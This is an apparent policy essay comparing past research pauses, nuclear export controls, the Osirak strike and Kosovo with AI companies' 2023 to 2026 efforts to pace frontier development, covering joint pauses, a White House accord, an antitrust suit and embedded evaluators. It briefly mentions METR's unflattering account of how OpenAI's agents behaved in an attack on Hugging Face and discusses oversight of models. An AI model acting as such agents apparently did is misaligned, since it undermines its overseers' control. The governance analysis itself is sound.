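In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. A virus that spreads between ferrets may also spread between people. In December an American advisory board urged both teams to leave key details out of their papers.

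On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012) announced in *Pause on avian flu transmission research* that they would stop such work for 60 days. The 39 signatories included the leaders of both teams. The advisory board's chair, Paul Keim, had helped to promote the idea, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. The board could only advise, and it got the halt by persuading the researchers it was worried about.

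The researchers extended the pause while governments reviewed safety conditions. That October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that scientists whose governments and institutions had approved the work should resume it. In January 2013 the signatories who had called the pause decided it had achieved enough and declared it over, although they wrote in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that only some countries had met its aims.

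The US government imposed the next pause. In 2014 workers at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked everyone already doing such work to stop voluntarily. Some virologists objected that this blocked research needed for vaccines and treatments, and the NIH exempted several projects. The funding pause lasted three times as long as the researchers' own pause, ending in December 2017 when the government replaced it with case-by-case review. It didn't need the researchers' agreement, but it couldn't bind laboratories that relied on other funding.

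### Seven exporters write rules for every buyer

India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. Canada and the United States said India had diverted material they had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, seven exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* lists the founders as Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2017), the seven included nearly every state with the technology and industry to supply nuclear equipment.

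Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to export nuclear items only on shared conditions, mainly that the buyer accept international inspections. At first these could cover the imported items alone, but since 1992 the group has normally required any buyer not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state to open all its nuclear work to inspection. No world body appointed the group, but it relies partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which already obliged members to demand inspections when they exported nuclear material. The group's *Why was the NSG created?* describes its first meetings as an attempt to interpret that duty consistently.

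The group has grown from seven members to 48, partly because states that began exporting wanted to help write the rules. Its effect on the spread of nuclear weapons is harder to establish. In 1978 France, under American pressure, withdrew from a contract to build Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. Pakistan turned to enriching uranium instead, bought many of the parts through front companies, and tested a bomb in 1998. Iraq also bought useful equipment from firms in member countries during the 1980s, because the group's list left out most items that also have civilian uses. The members added such items after inspectors discovered Iraq's programme in 1991. Export controls probably made these projects slower and more expensive, but nobody knows how many other countries they discouraged from starting.

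Outsiders have long resented the group. Daily Times' *Pakistan, India and the NSG* reports that many countries have called it a cartel of nuclear technology owners. Four of the seven founders had nuclear weapons, and the rules didn't require them to disarm. India has a more specific grievance about membership, which it has sought for years. Opponents, led by China, say that countries should join the Non-Proliferation Treaty first, but IDSA's *The Non-Proliferation Orthodoxies Stalling India’s NSG Bid* points out that some early members hadn't. France, a founder, stayed out of the treaty until 1992. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from its usual inspection rule, and Pakistan remained unconvinced that the rules were impartial.

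Critics who accept the group's purpose mostly want it to treat outsiders better. Reitmann (2023), in *Reforming the London Club*, calls for more transparency and more contact with non-member countries. Batool, in *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*, wants clear criteria for admitting states that haven't signed the treaty, and fair access to civilian nuclear power for poor countries threatened by climate change.

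### Israel bombs an Iraqi reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. Israel said it was acting in self-defence, because Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear bombs. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel had never joined, and inspectors had access to the site.

The UN Security Council, including Israel's ally the United States, voted unanimously to condemn Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. In Resolution 487, it declared that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. Israel neither compensated Iraq nor allowed the inspections, and the Council imposed no penalty.

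Defenders of Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor say that it kept a brutal dictator from getting the bomb before the Gulf War of 1991. Several scholars doubt this. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter argues that the reactor wasn't well suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses Iraqi sources to show that the attack had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but it also led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. The programme was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

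Braut-Hegghammer's account fits the evidence better than a simple claim of success or failure, though it can't rule out that Saddam Hussein would have started a weapons programme even with an undamaged reactor. The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* argues that even a temporary halt can leave time for other events to intervene. That happened in Iraq, where defeat in 1991 brought in inspectors who dismantled the programme. But the Israeli planners couldn't have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later.

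After the Gulf War, Washington moved "from condemnation to acclamation" of Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, according to the Jerusalem Post. Farley, in *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*, writes that the attack gradually became respectable, and suspects that this has made it easier for governments to consider other preventive strikes. By contrast, Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*, published the year before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, treats Osirak as a warning about miscalculation.

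### "Illegal but legitimate" in Kosovo

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from persecuting ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. NATO was not acting in self-defence, and it had no authorisation because Russia was committed to vetoing any enforcement action. NATO's 19 governments cited a humanitarian emergency, and one of them, Belgium, also pleaded necessity before the International Court of Justice. Yugoslavia gave in after eleven weeks.

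*The Kosovo Report* (2000), by the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, found the bombing campaign illegal, because the Security Council hadn't approved it, but legitimate. One reason, according to RFE/RL, was that every diplomatic avenue had been exhausted. The commission, set up on the initiative of Sweden's prime minister, didn't want this finding to become a general licence for intervention. It drew from Kosovo "a valuable lesson of skepticism and caution" and, according to the United Nations' *Kosovo Commission Briefing* (2000), listed eleven conditions for justified intervention that it hoped the General Assembly would adopt.

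There are serious objections to calling even NATO's bombing "illegal but legitimate", a phrase a company might borrow to defend sabotaging a rival. The alliance decided for itself that diplomacy had failed. The commission acknowledged that NATO's threats had violated the Charter and were hard to reconcile with a peaceful settlement, though it thought the two sides' minimum demands were incompatible. The bombing also failed to protect people at first. After it began, Yugoslav forces drove hundreds of thousands of Kosovo Albanians from their homes, and NATO's bombs killed several hundred civilians.

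Many governments feared the precedent. Six months before the report appeared, the Group of 77, which represents most developing countries, had rejected any right of humanitarian intervention, saying it had no basis in the UN Charter. Russia later cited Kosovo to defend its conduct in Georgia and Crimea. If a well-meaning alliance may ignore the Security Council, other states can claim good intentions and do the same.

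No wider body approved the bombing afterwards. In its first days the Security Council rejected, by 12 votes to 3, a Russian draft demanding that it stop, and in June the Council authorised an international force to keep the peace. Neither vote amounted to approval after the fact, although supporters read them that way. Rejecting a condemnation does not give permission, and once Yugoslavia had withdrawn, Kosovo needed peacekeepers whether or not the war had been lawful. In 2005 the UN's members agreed that they had a responsibility to protect people from genocide and ethnic cleansing, but said any use of force should go through the Security Council. They never adopted the commission's alternative.

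### Why people went along

| Case | Who acted, and on what authority | Means | Who resisted | Who complied | Later approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Eleven biologists, with the Academy's endorsement | Voluntary halt, then conditions on federal grants | Some biologists; Cambridge's council | Apparently every laboratory | Yes, from the NIH and later from Cambridge |
| Influenza | 39 researchers on their own authority (2012); the US government as funder (2014) | Voluntary halt; halt to new grants | Some virologists | The signatories; researchers seeking federal grants | In part, through government safety reviews |
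| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Seven exporting states, partly under a treaty | Refusal to sell | India, Pakistan and other outsiders | Most buyers | In part, from members of the treaty |
| Osirak | Israel, claiming self-defence | Airstrike | Iraq; the Security Council | Nobody | No, the Council condemned it |
| Kosovo | NATO, claiming a humanitarian emergency | Eleven weeks of bombing | Yugoslavia, Russia, China | Yugoslavia, under fire | Only for the peace terms |

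The recombinant DNA rules had almost every advantage. The biologists first restricted their own work, a public agency that controlled their funding then ratified the restrictions, and the result looked like a success. Because these advantages came together, the case is a poor guide to which of them mattered, but the other four cases had only some of them.

Self-binding has the best record of securing compliance among peers. Both groups of biologists asked others to join a halt that they were observing themselves, and no laboratory is known to have broken either halt. Berg and his colleagues bound themselves before anyone had agreed to follow, which is surprising because players in the Amsterdam experiment usually refused to bind themselves while someone else stayed free. But the scientists were giving up only a few months of work, and a competitor who carried on would have had trouble publishing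 the results. Their restraint also did not satisfy the people of Cambridge, who bore some of the risk and had no part in the decision.

Whoever controls a scarce input can get people to comply with rules they disagree with. Researchers who disliked the 2014 US pause on funding for gain-of-function research still couldn't get new federal grants for it, and countries that resent the Nuclear Suppliers Group still accept the inspections it requires if they want a reactor. But people who resent the rules have a reason to look for another source, and Pakistan found one. The biologists had less reason to look because many of them had helped write the rules.

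Later approval seems to help most when the body that gives it could have refused. Cambridge's review board could have recommended a ban, and its decision against one persuaded opponents who had ignored Harvard's assurances. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed the exporters' main rule, which made full inspections a condition for new nuclear supplies, and this gave the rule the backing of far more countries. India and Pakistan, which hadn't joined the treaty, had no say and remained the rule's most prominent opponents.

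Enforcement can also gain acceptance by succeeding, but an enforcer has to act before knowing the outcome. Israel's strike gained admirers because of a war that nobody foresaw, and historians still dispute whether the strike helped. Success is just as hard to judge when nothing goes wrong. None of the feared accidents with recombinant DNA happened, which could mean that the precautions worked or that there was never much danger. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued its guidelines and so had reason to defend them, insists that a fair judgement of Asilomar must ignore both the absence of accidents and the later benefits of the research.

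### Where AI differs

Frontier AI has fewer important actors than molecular biology had in 1975. Berg invited scientists from 13 countries to Asilomar, while about a dozen companies in a few countries could train a frontier model. Having few actors should make agreement easier, and it made the Nuclear Suppliers Group possible. The group's founders included the United States and the Soviet Union, but both already had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep them from others. The United States and China are both still trying to get more powerful AI, so a rule that satisfied them would have to restrain them as well as others.

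Commercial stakes are much higher in AI than they were at Asilomar. Most of the people there worked for universities or public laboratories, and only a handful came from companies such as Merck and General Electric. Herbert Boyer, who signed Berg's letter, co-founded Genentech in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. A biologist who waited seven months lost some time and perhaps a discovery, whereas a frontier developer might lose its customers and investors. The developer also wouldn't depend on a government grant that could be withheld, but a chip supplier could put similar pressure on it by withholding chips. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is therefore a closer parallel than Asilomar for enforcing a measure on unwilling developers.

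The parallel with nuclear exports is still imperfect. Few countries want to buy a reactor, and each sale takes years to negotiate, but manufacturers sell advanced chips in huge numbers to ordinary businesses. Each bomb also needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium, while anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them at almost no cost.

Violations of AI safety rules would also be harder to detect. A biologist who broke the moratorium could gain little without publishing, but a developer can sell a model, or use it internally, without revealing how it was trained. Satellites can find a large data centre, as they can a reactor, but they can't see what the chips are computing. Even nuclear projects can stay hidden, as Iraq showed by running a secret programme for almost a decade while inspectors visited its declared sites. States that threaten sabotage to deter one another's AI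 projects should expect the most determined developers to respond similarly, by moving somewhere harder to find.

### The cases people forget

Asilomar is famous partly because scientists did what the organisers asked. Some similar appeals have failed. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their research on nuclear chain reactions secret, in case Germany used it to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published its results anyway. In March 2015 Berg and another veteran of Asilomar, David Baltimore, joined a call for a worldwide moratorium on making inheritable changes to the human genome. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

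Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists have called for twenty pauses and five held. If people remember four of the five that held but only three of the fifteen that failed, they will think pauses work more than half the time, when only a quarter did.

Military cases have a similar bias, because a strike that never happens attracts little attention. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* therefore covers cases in which governments considered bombing nuclear facilities but didn't, as well as cases in which they did. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided not to. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the nuclear war that some of those officials feared didn't follow. Anyone who studied only Osirak would miss this evidence that waiting can also turn out well.

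The public record may also leave out some successful enforcement. When a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses a sale, it normally tells the other members in confidence, so the public rarely learns of buyers who then gave up.

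## Attempts by AI companies to restrain themselves and their rivals, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI's business used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the decision last. Four of the six directors dismissed him on 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal. By 22 November Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

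Their reasons came out slowly. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that he misinformed directors about the company's safety processes. Sutskever later testified that he had written other directors a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about safety or the pace of development. These accounts are partly compatible, because a board needs to trust what its chief executive tells it in order to supervise safety.

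So the directors weren't enforcing any particular safety measure, but the case shows that legal authority achieves little when the people under it can leave. Microsoft offered to hire everyone and already had the computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the same work could have continued there. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. Although their revolt strongly suggests that they didn't accept the decision, it is poor evidence that the board had no right to make it.

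A company that restrains itself faces no such revolt, but it can later drop the restraint. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, regardless of what its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a later Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and objects that Anthropic would never have to keep it because at least one rival would always refuse.

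### The campaign to slow down together

The 2026 campaign began with employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who asked the US government in a July letter to help build the means to slow AI development. Both companies endorsed the letter, according to The AI Daily Brief. Days earlier, nearly every major technology company had signed a different letter, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI signed that letter after a brief delay, and Anthropic didn't sign it.

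In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the later training of its newest models, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

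Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. By pacing, Amodei means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and giving outsiders enough time to confirm that they have, without halting training. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying AI models to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He proposed three steps:

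1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access who check its safety practice and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

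The second step needed government help. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as asking for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain kinds of safety conversations, which would let willing companies restrain themselves together. It also quotes his view that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective method, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Of the two measures, only regulation would be enforcement.

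Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman also promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. The American and Chinese governments, which mattered most, were hostile. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, reports two Chinese responses. A foreign ministry spokesman said that scaremongering and confrontation would make it harder for countries to govern AI together, and Global Times, a state newspaper, dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". China's reaction is unsurprising, since Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to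 restrict its supply of chips.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs allege the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times any loss they can prove. Their case relies on executives' public statements, without leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Two days after Amodei wrote that some conversations would need a waiver, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's as proof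 that they went ahead anyway.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump, who had just rejected a slowdown, signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

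The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

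The accord's deadlines are for setting up procedures. A company that hires an auditor by December 31 has met that milestone, whatever the auditor later finds. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and none of the milestones limits how fast a company may improve its models. That may be why the accord attracted Meta and Nvidia, which hadn't joined the call for pacing.

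### Two statements on 30 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. He said that no incident prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

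The delay was partial because smaller research runs continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, was moving more than 100 other employees, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

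Anthropic also adopted a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants the law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, and would let an agency lengthen it. He compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. It would give people time to study a model before developers use it to build its successor.

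The company's own wait is at most a quarter as long as the one it wants Congress to require. A critic could call this difference hypocrisy, though it is also expected in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead.

The wait is part of a larger plan for federal law. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. A government agency, or assessors it licensed, would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The agency could block the training or deployment of any model whose safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. Lotz reports that he also wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further.

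Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours later. They proposed limits that could rise as safety methods improve on how much smarter than people AI may become. They also proposed that a developer show it has adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

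To measure capability they suggested perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p_N* are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the *N* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p_N*)/*N*).

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Models actually predict fragments of words, so perplexity depends on how the model divides the test text as well as on the text itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the outlet's article. A rule based on perplexity would therefore need a common test before anyone could enforce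 it.

The Chinese article also identifies the main difference between the two statements. Amodei says who should enforce the rules and would give that body the power to block a model. OpenAI describes industry-wide standards without saying what role governments should have or what should happen to a company that ignores the standards.

### Whom each measure binds

| How it came about | Measure | Who can end or change it |
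|---|---|---|
| A company imposed it on itself | OpenAI's pauses in training | OpenAI |
| A company imposed it on itself | Anthropic's delay and 14-day rule | Anthropic |
| A company imposed it on itself | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company |
| Companies agreed on it | Talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Any participant, or a court |
| Companies agreed on it with the White House | The accord and its milestones | Any signatory, for itself |
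| A company asked government for it | Antitrust waiver for safety talks | The government |
| A company asked government for it | Compulsory tests, evaluators and a 60–90 day wait | Congress and an agency |

Only the compulsory measures at the bottom of the table could bind an unwilling developer, and they don't exist yet. No company in the campaign is known to have tried to stop a rival by sabotaging it or cutting off its computing power.

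A related bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require frontier developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). For three years, a companion provision would override state laws on how developers build models, which conflicts with Amodei's wish for a floor. In mid-September the bill's sponsor was hoping for a hearing in November.

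Several important companies stayed out of the campaign or supported it only in words. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Musk endorsed pacing, but *Free to Build* (aicentral, 2026) reports that in May the White House had shelved a draft order with 90-day pre-release reviews after he and Zuckerberg lobbied against it. The order Trump signed in June requests up to 30 days' early access from developers, who can refuse. Hassabis also endorsed pacing, yet *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an anonymous and unsympathetic post, reports four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. No Chinese developer is known to have joined.

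Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, so fewer training runs would mean fewer orders. His opposition matters more than another developer's would, because a private group that wanted to cut off a reluctant rival's supply of chips would probably need Nvidia's help.

### Whether a joint slowdown would be a cartel

The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose four companies each spend $20 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with each other. If they agree to train half as often, each saves $10 billion without losing customers to the others, and the public waits longer for better models. The same agreement might also prevent a catastrophe. So we can't tell whether the companies want a slowdown for safety or for profit just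 from the savings that critics often point out.

The American Conservative compares the plan to the railway cartels, which lobbied for laws that made every railway publish its rates. Publishing the rates exposed any member that secretly undercut the others. Evaluators who reported on every company's training could expose cheating in much the same way. This is a good objection to a private pact, because the monitoring that makes a safety agreement credible would also hold a cartel together.

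Sincere concern for safety may not help the companies in court. In 1978 a professional society that forbade engineers to compete on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Stan notes that the plaintiffs in the AI case don't claim the safety fears are fake, and under this precedent they may not need to. The plaintiffs will have more trouble proving that the companies agreed to slow down. Executives praised an essay and held talks, but each company can say that it chose its own pauses.

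*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes its own way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The plaintiffs answer that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency has ordered the companies to do any of this.

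Asking for legislation is legally much safer than making a private agreement. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. A private agreement about how fast the public gets new technology therefore carries the most legal risk, and it is also where the companies have the weakest claim to legitimacy.

### Regulatory capture and the missing mandate

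Legislation doesn't remove the suspicion that the companies are serving their own interests. In 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In 2026 he added an argument that doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. He said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI" (Fortune, 2026), referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He argued that developers would wait in long queues to have models approved, and that the United States would fall behind China, which wouldn't adopt the same constraints.

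Queues are a danger if the agency is small and the law covers many developers. Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. An agency might keep up with only about a dozen developers, but the number depends on where the law sets its threshold. According to a post quoted by Hot Air, sample legislation from Anthropic covered models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ that current frontier models use. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. In his November essay, Amodei leaves the threshold to a regulator, so a small developer still can't tell whether the law would cover it.

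Public criticism has had some effect. According to UA.News, after a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress came to light in October, one of its leading lobbyists promised to revise the part about overriding state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks this openness counts against the charge of capture. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and in private, and that business loses influence once an issue becomes politically important. He may be right about the main features of a law, which voters and journalists will notice, but its definitions and testing methods attract much less attention.

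OpenAI's plan for regulation, published in June, has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan described federal pre-emption of state law in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of it relied on. Congress could enact the pre-emption quickly, but most of the safety system would still need to be built.

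Karpf thinks no company should be allowed to shape its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere, but notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. In Karpf's view, Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself and supports government rules only when they give Anthropic an advantage, such as a rule making rivals adopt the tests it already uses. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could use its existing powers much more aggressively.

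Amodei's later essay answers part of this. It says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. It also says that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness, which would be an odd proposal from a company trying to capture its regulator. Amodei still has no mandate, but he is asking for a law from Congress, which does. Its members can take the proposal, change the parts that favour Anthropic and ignore the rest.

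Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. This is a fair criticism of an agency that could block any model it judged too capable. The usual answer is to give developers a right of appeal. Amodei's outline does require a defined administrative process before the agency blocks a model.

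### Embedded evaluators and claims that outsiders can't check

Outsiders cannot directly check Anthropic's claimed delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody else saw the original schedule or will see the training run begin. Anthropic had already listed the delay among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so Tech Trenches believes that there was a delay, but the dates and the standard for resuming still come from Anthropic itself. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

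OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A developer in that position can't tell whether its caution is part of a joint effort or simply gives a competitor an advantage.

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf objects that those supervisors are effective only because the state requires them and can fine the bank. He expects evaluators without that backing to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He also sees a problem with pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000, and evaluators paid a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there. If they were paid the full amount, the money would come from people deeply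 invested in the company.

Karpf also quotes a critic who says that METR, the nonprofit Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is too small, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take back. The American Conservative adds that METR says it takes no money from AI companies but gets some funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

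These ties aren't evidence that any evaluator has hidden anything, and METR published an unflattering account of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. But the objection is about incentives, and it is stronger against Accenture, which could lose about $200 million a year by offending its client.

An evaluator's independence may depend less on who pays them than on who appoints them. American banks pay fees that fund one of their main federal supervisors, yet a bank can't dismiss an examiner it dislikes. A law could similarly tax AI developers to fund evaluators and let a public agency choose who sits in each company. Amodei's proposed law would allow evaluators from the government or from private organisations licensed by the government. Independent evaluators might still fail to get problems fixed. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023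 found that Federal Reserve supervisors had noticed some of the bank's problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says that neither has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because each has trade secrets to protect. This already makes it harder for evaluators to check what matters most for pacing, because they can't confirm that a company has stopped using its newest model to improve the next one if they can't see how it trains its models.

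### China

Hot Air argues that Amodei's law would bind only American companies, while Chinese developers have published new flagship models nearly every month this year. One of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Hot Air also doubts that a Chinese company would ever admit Western auditors, or that restrictions on Nvidia's chips will keep working as other sources of computing power improve.

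Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If each new model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, and nothing made up the time, the lead would shrink by six months over two generations of models. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. Some Chinese developers may also learn by copying American ones, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing, and slower American progress would give them less to copy. It is therefore very uncertain how much a legal wait would shorten the lead, but it would probably shorten it somewhat.

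In reply, Amodei proposes slowing China as well, through tighter export controls on chips. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes. But export controls make an agreement with China harder to reach, because every restriction helps Beijing describe pacing as a plan to keep China behind.

Chinese officials seem to recognise the danger. Their AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, Hot Air notes. But two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a road map for achieving it. American researchers also work on self-improvement while their employers warn against it, so the road map doesn't prove that Beijing would refuse an agreement binding both countries.

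### Too weak for the danger

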